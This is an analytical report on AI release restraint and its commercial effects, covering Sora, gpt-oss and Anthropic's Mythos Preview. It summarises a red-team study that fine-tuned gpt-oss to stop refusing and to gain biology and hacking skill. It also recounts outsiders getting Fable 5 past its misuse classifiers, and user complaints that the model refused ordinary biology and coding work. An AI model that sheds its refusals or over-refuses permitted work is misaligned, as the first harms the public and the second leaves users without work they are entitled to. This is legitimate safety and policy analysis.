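Annual recurring revenue is annualised revenue from subscriptions and contracts. The figures for 2023 and 2024 follow from Asplund's estimate in *ElevenLabs at $90M ARR*, and those for November 2026 are estimates from Sacra's *ElevenLabs*. Staniszewski gave the lower figure for the end of 2025 in an interview, which Mehta reported in *ElevenLabs CEO says the voice AI startup crossed $330 million ARR* (2026). The higher figure and the one for May come from Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs, creator of Suno rival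 ElevenMusic, tops $500M in annual revenue* (2026). The valuations of $3.3 billion and $11 billion come from SiliconANGLE's *Voice AI startup ElevenLabs more than triples valuation in $500M round* (2026).

Most of this growth at ElevenLabs probably did not result from OpenAI's restraint. ElevenLabs was already growing fast when OpenAI previewed Voice Engine. Even if the period of restraint is counted from late 2022, when OpenAI first had the model, ElevenLabs already existed and could not have known about an unannounced project. Much of its recent growth has come from automated agents that answer customers' calls, according to Sacra. The bank Revolut, for example, began using them for customer support in January 2026. These agents can use stock voices, which OpenAI also sells.

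ElevenLabs benefited because OpenAI did not offer a cheap voice-cloning service. How much it benefited depends on how many of its customers pay mainly for cloning, which the company does not disclose. The case is still the clearest example so far of a developer giving up sales for safety, because OpenAI had a finished product, a ready market and no obvious commercial reason to stay out of it.

### Video: why Sora took ten months

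OpenAI showed Sora on 15 February 2024 and released it on 9 December, almost ten months later. The model could generate videos up to a minute long, according to *Skapa video från text*, the Swedish version of OpenAI's announcement. Its demonstration clips, including one of a woman walking through neon-lit Tokyo, looked far better than most people had thought possible. OpenAI said it would take several safety steps before putting Sora into its products. In the meantime, it gave the model to some artists and film-makers, and to specialists in misinformation, hateful content and bias, who looked for flaws.

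Some evidence supports the safety explanation. In March 2024 Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the company would not release anything if it lacked confidence about the effect on elections. Sora came out five weeks after the American presidential election. OpenAI also reported that outside testers in nine countries had tried more than 15,000 generations between September and December. At launch, it let only a few users upload pictures of real people.

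But OpenAI also lacked the computing power to offer Sora widely. According to KrASIA, early reports suggested that the first version needed about ten seconds to make each second of video. Sora Turbo, the version OpenAI released, made four ten-second videos in 72 seconds during a demonstration, or 1.8 seconds for each second of video. That is five to six times as fast, if the two measurements are comparable. Even then, subscribers paying $20 a month could make only about 50 videos a month, and OpenAI had to stop new sign-ups on the first day because it had underestimated demand.

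In October 2024 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, told Reddit users that the company still had to improve Sora, deal with safety problems such as impersonation, and find more computing power. His answer is probably close to the truth. The February version was a striking research result but too slow and expensive to sell to millions of people. The outside testing that OpenAI described in most detail began only in September, when the company was already preparing a product. Without any safety work, OpenAI might have launched Sora a few weeks or months earlier, but not in February.

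Several American companies launched video generators during those ten months. Luma AI opened Dream Machine on 12 June, and Runway began selling its Gen-3 Alpha model at the start of July. Sora may have sped up these launches, but it was not why the companies entered the market. Runway had sold video generation since 2023, and Google and Meta also had video models before Sora appeared, as Coinspeaker's *OpenAI Unveils Sora Text-to-Video Generative AI Model* (2024) noted.

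### Kling

Kuaishou, which runs one of China's largest short-video apps, released Kling on 6 June 2024. It could make videos up to two minutes long, twice Sora's limit, and was available as a public demo in China while OpenAI had still given no release date for Sora, according to DailyAI's *Chinese text-to-video generator Kling released to rival Sora* (2024). Kuaishou opened it to users in other countries in late July.

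Kling began as a response to Sora. DoNews' *BAT同台投资30亿美元，可灵完成视频生成最高融资* (2026) reported that Kuaishou formally approved the project only after OpenAI had shown its model. Team leader Gai Kun told members that they would make the world's first usable video generator and surpass Sora. They had until June, and had to use whatever chips Gai could spare from his other work. Many were what he called "off-brand" cards, made by companies other than Nvidia, the usual supplier.

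When Gai saw that OpenAI had published demonstration videos without releasing the model, he concluded that foreign companies would struggle to offer a commercial product soon and sped up work on Kling, according to 界面新闻's *估值180亿美元！快手可灵AI融资30亿美元，腾讯阿里等加持* (2026). This is rare direct evidence that a rival changed its schedule because a model was unavailable.

This account comes with some reservations. Both articles appeared in July 2026, when Kling had just raised a great deal of money and had good reason to tell a heroic story about its origins. Gai had worked on visual AI at Kuaishou before 2024, so the team did not start from nothing. OpenAI also does not offer its products in mainland China, so Kling would have had little competition from Sora at home whatever OpenAI did. The delay gave Kuaishou the chance to reach customers elsewhere first.

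OpenAI's demonstration of Sora may have helped Kuaishou more than the delay in releasing it did. By publishing the videos, OpenAI proved that such a model was possible and gave competitors a target ten months before it could sell the product. If it had kept Sora secret until December, Kuaishou would have had neither the prompt to build a rival nor a deadline for releasing one. A shortage of computing power caused at least part of the delay, so the safety tests can explain only part of Kling's head start.

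### What became of Sora and Kling

OpenAI released a second version of Sora in September 2025, along with an app for sharing videos. The app topped Apple's US app charts, but OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close the app. Sora was using a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget that the team would instead research simulations of the physical world for use in robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). A $1 billion deal with Disney also ended, according to Field's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026).

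The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the last day for developers. In an interview published in 闻乐 and 文婷's *奥特曼也逃不过刷TikTok上瘾，Sora背后最抓马的一段来了* (2026), Sam Altman later explained that OpenAI had made progress with coding agents and wanted to concentrate its chips and staff on more important work. In November 2026, DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) reported that OpenAI seemed about to revive Sora, but the company had not confirmed it.

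Kling has outlasted Sora. It had 100 million users by June 2026, and film-makers have used it in professional productions, including the animated feature *Mini Boss*, according to ITBear's *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026). In July Kuaishou agreed to sell a stake in Kling for up to $3 billion, which valued the business at about $18 billion, or roughly three-quarters of Kuaishou's market value. 魏 (2026) observed in *快手装不下180亿美元的可灵AI* that both products had lacked computing power, and that OpenAI had closed Sora while Kuaishou raised outside money for Kling.

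Kling's business is small for its valuation. In 2025 it had revenue of about 1.1 billion yuan, or roughly $150 million, and lost 1.9 billion yuan. Sales rose to 1.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou's Kling AI revenue tops RMB850 million in Q2* (2026). But DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏* reported that brokers expected no growth from the second quarter to the third.

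Kuaishou's advantage from releasing Kling early has also shrunk. 虎嗅's *腾讯、阿里、百度，历史性同台，快手旗下可灵AI首轮融资落地* (2026) attributes this to two Chinese products, ByteDance's Seedance and Alibaba's HappyHorse. Almost all makers of short online dramas in China now use Seedance, and ByteDance plans to invest nearly eight times as much as Kuaishou this year. Kuaishou fell to a net loss of 960 million yuan in the third quarter of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss* (2026). Falling advertising and live-streaming sales contributed heavily to the loss, as did spending on AI.

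The lost sales were minor for OpenAI. Even if it had captured all of Kling's 2025 revenue, that would have added less than 1 percent to its annualised revenue at the end of the year. OpenAI would also have needed chips to generate the videos, and in 2026 it decided it had better uses for them.

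## OpenAI delays its open-weight model in 2025 while Chinese models spread

In 2025 OpenAI prepared to publish the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2. It postponed the release twice, the second time for safety tests, and published the model as gpt-oss on 5 August. In the five weeks before its release, Chinese developers released several strong open-weight models, and Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads. American open models had been losing ground since long before then, so the delay may have hurt their position less than the timing suggests.

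### Two postponements

OpenAI had kept its language models closed for more than five years. Fortune (2025) reported that one reason OpenAI had given was that Chinese firms would use open models to improve their own. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering and nearly matched OpenAI's best public model. Altman then conceded that OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" about openness. Goldman (2025) quoted the phrase in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, when gpt-oss came out.

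Altman announced the open-weight model on 31 March and repeated the promise at the TED conference and before a US Senate committee, according to ASCII.jp. The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* reported that OpenAI had planned to release it before the end of June. On 10 June, Altman postponed the release until later in the summer, saying the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing". A month later, BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* noted that he had not explained what it was.

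On Friday 11 July, Altman again postponed the launch, which had been planned for the following week. This time he said that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and that he did not know how long this would take. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported the postponement the next day. OpenAI released the model 25 days after Altman announced the delay.

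If OpenAI would otherwise have released the model on June 30, the delay lasted 36 days. Based on the reasons Altman gave, the first 14 to 18 days were due to the research result and the remaining 18 to 22 were due to safety.

The evidence supports the safety explanation fairly well. Altman gave it at the time, and OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss in late July, as shown by its comparison with a Chinese model released on the 25th. OpenAI had also become more worried about biological risks that month. On 17 July it launched ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology, meaning it might help a novice create a known biological threat. As with GPT-2, a shortage of chips can't explain the delay.

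Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. Aidan Clark, who led the work on the model, said that OpenAI wanted to be proud of it "along every axis", according to Samaa TV. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released a much larger open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the day of the second postponement. OpenAI may have wanted time to avoid an unflattering comparison, though no public document shows that it did.

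### Why weights are different

A company can keep correcting a model that runs on its own servers, but, as with Stable Diffusion, it can't recall weights that others have copied. "This one can't be deprecated," Clark wrote of OpenAI's open-weight model in July 2025, using the industry's word for retiring an old model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without a misuse classifier and can fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of stripping the safeguards from one recent Chinese open-weight model at a few thousand dollars in computing.

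A developer of an open-weight model therefore has to complete testing before release that other developers can spread over the months after it. It has to test both the version it publishes and the versions an attacker could make from it.

### The worst-case test

OpenAI tried to build the kind of model an attacker might make from its open weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

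They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable, which confirmed that built-in refusals do little to prevent misuse of an open-weight model. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while it worked and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another model. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a program to find hidden text.

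The fine-tuned model improved substantially in biology. On OpenAI's own tests, it still scored lower than o3, a closed OpenAI model already on sale, except on one test where it scored a point higher. The comparison with other open-weight models mattered more for the decision, since attackers could already download those.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models |
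|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 |
| Long questions about creating biological threats | No clear difference from R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Clearly better than all three |

SecureBio, a non-profit that ran four further tests, found the fine-tuned model about three to five points better than R1-0528 on average.

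The training did little to improve the model's hacking ability. The model did slightly better on professional-level challenges but remained below o3, and no version could complete a simulated attack on a whole network without hints. Most of its failures came from general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them.

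Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open-weight models but would not advance them much. Their comparison probably overstates what it added, because they did not fine-tune the Chinese models in the same way. But the test may have understated the absolute danger, because the training data was small and the software around the model was simple, and a real attacker could spend longer on both. They also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could eventually reach a high level of risk without any single release appearing to be the cause.

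OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) partly shows what OpenAI did in July. OpenAI had started with R1-0528 as the main comparison and added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when they came out. Three groups of outside experts made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the experts considered most urgent. It added a test, updated another and trained the model on more data about laboratory errors. OpenAI did not date these changes, and SecureBio had finished its analysis before Kimi K2 appeared, so some of the safety work came before the second postponement.

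The new Chinese models also made it easier for OpenAI to release gpt-oss. If OpenAI had released it in early July, a fine-tuned version would generally have outperformed the best open-weight model OpenAI had tested. By August, two newer open-weight models were about as capable in biology, so releasing gpt-oss added less to what was already available.

### What Chinese developers released

The table lists the main Chinese open-weight language models released between the second postponement and the launch of gpt-oss. The developers reported the scores themselves. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench Verified measures how many real software bugs a model can fix.

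| Released in 2025 | Model | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 1 trillion | 75.1% | 65.8% |
| 21 July | Qwen 3 Instruct, updated (Alibaba) | 235 billion | 77.5% | |
| 22 July | Qwen 3 Coder (Alibaba) | 480 billion | | 69.6% |
| 25 July | Qwen 3 Thinking, updated (Alibaba) | 235 billion | 81.1% | |
| 28 July | GLM-4.5 (Zhipu, also called Z.ai) | 355 billion | 79.1% | 64.2% |
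| 5 August | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 117 billion | 80.1% | 62.4% |

The developers tested their models with different software, so gaps of a few points mean little. OpenAI's much smaller model roughly matched the best Chinese models in science and was slightly behind them in programming. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) stressed that the larger of the two gpt-oss models could run on a single data-centre chip and that the smaller, with 21 billion parameters, needed only 16 gigabytes of memory. Chinese developers had small models too. On 29 July the programmer Willison reported that a reduced version of GLM-4.5 had written a Space Invaders game on his two-and-a-half-year-old laptop.

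If OpenAI had kept to its July date, it would have launched a few days after Kimi K2 and before the other four. For about a week, it would have had the best open-weight model on many reasoning tests, including competition mathematics, where Kimi K2 was much weaker. There is no sign that the Chinese companies released their models because OpenAI had postponed its own. Moonshot launched Kimi K2 on the day OpenAI announced the delay, so it could not have been responding to it, and Alibaba's models updated a series it had begun in April.

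### Did the weeks matter?

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 open language models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. In March 2025, American models had 177 million downloads in total and Chinese models had 97 million. The Chinese total passed the American one in late July, while OpenAI was running its extra tests, and was 23 million ahead by the end of the month.

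OpenAI could not have prevented this by releasing gpt-oss on time. The larger model had 788,000 downloads two weeks after its launch and 2.7 million after 30 days. By May 2026, the smaller one had almost twice as many downloads as the larger. If that ratio also held at the start, the two models together would have had 2 to 3 million downloads by the end of July with a mid-July launch, or about 8 million with a launch at the end of June, both well below 23 million. Lambert and Brand changed their counting method that summer, so the exact date China took the lead is uncertain.

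The delay's effect looks even smaller compared with the later gap in downloads. By March 2026 the Chinese lead had grown to 428 million. OpenAI had 79 million downloads in total by then, an average of 2 to 3 million a week, so three more weeks would have added about 7 million.

Users remained interested in gpt-oss despite the delay. A week after its release, the larger model had 19 times as many downloads as the tenth most popular model of its size had at the same age. After six months, it had 20 times as many. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes gpt-oss as the only family from a new provider in late 2025 that showed signs of shifting the overall balance.

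Downloads are a rough measure of use, because automated software downloads small models repeatedly, while a company may download a large one once and use it for millions of customers. Kimi K2 and other models from newer Chinese labs made up very little of the download totals, yet American start-ups were adapting large Chinese models for their own products. The maker of Cursor, a popular coding tool, built its Composer model on one.

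Other measures also show that Chinese models were rising well before the summer of 2025. Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in quality in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 1 percent of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and at least 40 percent by May 2025, a month before OpenAI's first postponement. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) puts China's share of downloads at 17.1 percent and America's at 15.8 percent among models created in the year to August 2025. It counts each user at most once a day and includes image and speech models. The combined share of Google, Meta and OpenAI had been shrinking since 2022, although at first they lost it mainly to hobbyists and online communities.

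OpenAI's long absence from open-weight language models is a more likely cause of the spread of Chinese models than its 2025 delay. Five years and nine months passed between the full release of GPT-2 and the release of gpt-oss, and the three weeks of extra safety tests account for about 1 percent of that time. The success of gpt-oss suggests that OpenAI could have won many users with an open model in 2023 or 2024. Anthropic published no weights for its Claude models, and Google kept its best models closed while releasing the smaller Gemma models.

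But American secrecy is only part of the explanation, because Meta had published the weights of its Llama models throughout. Those models kept the United States ahead until July 2025. Developers largely rejected Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, Meta's share of open-model use fell from 37 percent in January 2025 to nothing by August. Because the other leading American labs kept their best models closed, the country had depended heavily on Meta, and no other American company was ready to replace it. Alibaba, meanwhile, offered good models in almost every size.

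### Chinese models in American companies

The Chinese lead has since grown. In August 2026 Alibaba said that people had downloaded its models more than 3 billion times in six months. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had counted 418 million downloads for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's so far that year. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found Qwen in 22 percent of scientific papers that used a single family of language models, and gpt-oss in 0.7 percent.

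On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published findings from a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI models. They had questioned the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. The companies used the models for customer support, programming and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

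IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details for two of them. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months.

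The committees found that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model could compete on both price and performance. They attributed much of the Chinese progress to distilling American models, and the low prices partly to state support. Their first recommendation was to build an American alternative. Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

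By the time of the investigation, gpt-oss had been available for free for 15 months. A company that had picked a Chinese model in July 2025 because OpenAI's was late could have switched during that time. Some may have stayed because switching was inconvenient, as DoorDash's estimate suggests, but the committees cited price and performance.

It is also unclear how much China gains from this use. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, and running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. The committees were more worried about what happens once companies depend on the models. Some newer licences already require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

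## Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 2025 and concluded that it added little to what attackers could already download. Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. It said it would not sell the model to the public because the model was better than almost any human at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could fix their software first. Sixty-three days after the announcement, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. By then OpenAI had nearly caught up, but Anthropic's revenue had more than doubled in a quarter.

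### The April announcement

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came from its skill at programming and at working alone on long tasks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that an attacker can use to crash it, steal data or take control. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and the model found nearly all of them without human guidance.

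One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

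Outside tests supported the general claim. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reported that the model solved 73 percent of its expert-level hacking puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could solve any puzzles at that level. The institute also tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time. But the simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

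Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its 11 launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens.

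Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It wanted all its users to have models of that class eventually, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers. It intended to test those safeguards first on a less capable Opus model.

Mythos Preview was closer to being a product than most models American companies had previously held back. It had a price, partners had already used it for several weeks, and they could access it through Anthropic or three large cloud services. The main doubt about its readiness is how many customers Anthropic could have served.

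### How Fable 5 differed

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had its safeguards against hacking lifted. Anyone could use Fable 5, the same model with the safeguards in place. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, so the 63 days were the wait for a replacement at least as good as the original.

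Fable 5's main protection was a set of misuse classifiers that screened for requests related to hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

People trying to get past a classifier look for wording that it only just permits. Anthropic therefore set the classifier to flag many harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so that a user who found a small gap would usually get help only with something innocent, such as routine bug-fixing. As a result, many legitimate requests went to the weaker model, including most of those about biology and chemistry.

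Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a range of dangerous abilities at once. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

### Safety, chips and publicity

The evidence that Anthropic held the model back for safety is stronger than in most earlier cases. The company gave its reason on the day it restricted the model, said what would have to change before a general release, and then worked on those changes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number working on the hacking safeguards.

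The end of the restriction is a little harder to explain. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and, as far as it knew, all other developers had "yet to develop" sufficiently robust safeguards. A week later it released Fable 5 and said its safeguards were robust enough.

Anthropic cannot have built the classifiers in those seven days, since testers had been attacking them for weeks. The statement of 2 June may have been out of date, or the final decision may have been a late judgement call. Anthropic also had commercial reasons not to wait. OpenAI was selling a model of similar ability, and Anthropic had just announced that it was preparing to go public. No public document shows that either fact affected the date.

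A shortage of computing power is the most serious rival explanation for the restriction. Before the April announcement, Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post about Mythos. According to *Anthropic's Success Sparks Server Crunch* in The Information, Anthropic wrote in the draft that the model was "very expensive" to serve and would have to become "much more efficient before any general release". The article also reported that Claude had become less reliable because Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand.

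Events in June were consistent with that draft. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60 percent less than Mythos Preview, which suggests the newer model was much cheaper to run. Even so, Anthropic planned to include it in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, and to restore it when the company had enough capacity.

Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, a newsletter essay from the week after the announcement, suggested other commercial motives for the restriction. Chips that run Mythos for one customer cannot run Claude for another at the same time, so it made sense to reserve the model for companies able to pay a lot. Keeping it from the public also made distillation harder, which would help Anthropic keep its prices up. The essay still supported giving defenders the model first.

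Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in late April that "compute is not a constraint". The company was talking about adding about 70 organisations to Glasswing, and it could have enough chips for 120 organisations without having enough for millions of people.

Safety probably determined who got access in April. Anthropic chose its customers by what software they maintained and gave them up to $100 million of scarce computing capacity for free. If a lack of chips had been the only concern, it could have rationed the model by charging a high price or capping each customer's use, as it later did with Fable 5. Without any safety concerns, Anthropic might have sold the model to whoever would pay $125 per million tokens, but it probably would not have had enough chips to offer it to ordinary subscribers much before June.

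Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also advertises the product's power. OpenAI faced the same suspicion over GPT-2. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details.

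The objection about missing details was fair. Schneier's claim about the model's ability is less convincing, at least for complete attacks, because the AI Security Institute had run other leading models through the same simulation and none had finished it. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, on the day of the announcement, that the restriction sounded necessary. Anthropic may well have enjoyed the attention, but it could have attracted it without withholding a working product for nine weeks.

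### What the US government did

Anthropic itself decided to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, after talking to American officials about what the model could do. The government became involved when Anthropic wanted to loosen the restriction.

At the end of April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed expanding access from about 50 organisations to about 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials feared misuse and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without slowing the government's own use of the model. The National Security Agency was among the users. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks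 wider access*.

The fear of misuse had some basis. On the day Anthropic announced the restriction, a small group from a private online forum accessed Mythos without permission.

On 2 June, after several weeks of talks with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The White House seems to have delayed the expansion by about a month, but the eventual group was larger than the one it had opposed.

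On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the government then went much further, banning all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including US residents and Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and PBS reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised this with the White House.

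Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. In its tests, weaker models could also find them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. One flaw came with a demonstration of how to exploit it, which even Anthropic's small Haiku model could reproduce. Anthropic nevertheless trained a stricter classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

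Anthropic had no legal choice during those 19 days, so they do not count as release restraint. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company had declined to withdraw the model voluntarily when the administration asked. Anthropic was willing to wait while it judged the model unsafe, but not once it had decided the safeguards were adequate.

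### Revenue during the restriction

Anthropic's restriction covered most of the second quarter of 2026, and the government's order covered most of the rest. Anthropic therefore earned almost all of that quarter's revenue without selling a Mythos-class model to the public.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Change from previous quarter | Access to Mythos-class models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | | Early tests by partners |
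| Second | More than $11.5 billion | Up about 143% | Glasswing partners, and the public from 9 to 12 June |
| Third | $17.0 billion | Up about 48% | The public from 1 July |

*Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) gives the figures for the first two quarters, and the third figure comes from Anthropic. Annualised revenue gives a closer view of the weeks around the announcement. It was $19 billion after the first two months of the year, about $30 billion early in the second quarter (according to the investment firm InterCapital), and $47 billion in May.

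Anthropic grew extremely fast during the restriction, with no obvious jump after the general release. Growth slowed in the third quarter, and the company returned to an operating loss, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The slowdown does not mean that selling Fable 5 was a mistake, since sales become harder to double as they get larger.

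Anthropic also beat its own second-quarter forecast of $10.9 billion. The company may have made that forecast knowing that Mythos would stay off the market, so beating it shows only that the restriction caused no unexpected loss.

Anthropic could still have lost a lot of revenue. An extra 10 percent of sales in the second quarter would have been worth more than $1.1 billion, and nobody outside the company would have noticed it was missing while revenue was more than doubling. Two facts suggest the loss was smaller than that. Anthropic was short of chips, so most of the computing power it would have used for Mythos went to paying customers of its other models. It also released two better Opus models, 4.7 and 4.8, during the restriction, which gave those customers a reason to stay.

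No figure for sales to Glasswing partners seems to be public. The $100 million in credits was less than 1 percent of the quarter's revenue, and a company would normally spend less than the list price to provide that much use.

Investors did not seem troubled by the restriction either. They valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, while it was withholding its best model. On 1 June the company announced that it had filed confidentially for a share offering. The government posed a greater risk to the offering. Bove pointed out that investors might worry about a company whose products officials could switch off at any time.

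The offering went ahead in November at $83 a share, above the expected range of $70 to $78. The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* put the company's value at more than $1.4 trillion and the amount raised at about $68.5 billion if Anthropic sold all the shares on offer.

### Customers' complaints

The safeguards made the release possible, but within three days of the launch Anthropic acknowledged that many users found them too broad. The stricter classifier it added to satisfy the government made this worse by flagging more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

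*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes complaints after 1 July that Fable 5 would not answer basic biology questions and that coding had become more restricted. The model had also caused controversy by giving worse answers about how to build powerful AI systems. Other subscribers were angry that they would soon have to pay extra to use it, and Anthropic extended their access until 12 July.

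Anthropic also began keeping all data sent to its Mythos-class models, including data from business customers, for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. It admitted that this policy had "real costs for us with customers".

Nobody has published a count of customers who left over any of this, and third-quarter revenue makes a mass departure unlikely. Anthropic later made a change to the biology safeguards that "substantially reduces false positives", according to its announcement, which is listed on *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a successor.

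### OpenAI nearly catches up

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, but OpenAI took about three weeks. On 30 April the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview, and had done better on a range of hacking puzzles, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

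Each model had only ten attempts, so a difference of one success means very little. The institute's next comparison, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reported three successes for GPT-5.5 and included a newer version of Mythos Preview. That version could complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before.

| Simulated attack | Mythos Preview, first version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
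|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | None | 3 of 10 | None reported |

The institute also tested the models on six shorter exercises, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and solved the sixth every time once the institute removed a limit on how much text the model could process. By May, OpenAI had matched the model Anthropic announced in April, but Anthropic had since improved it.

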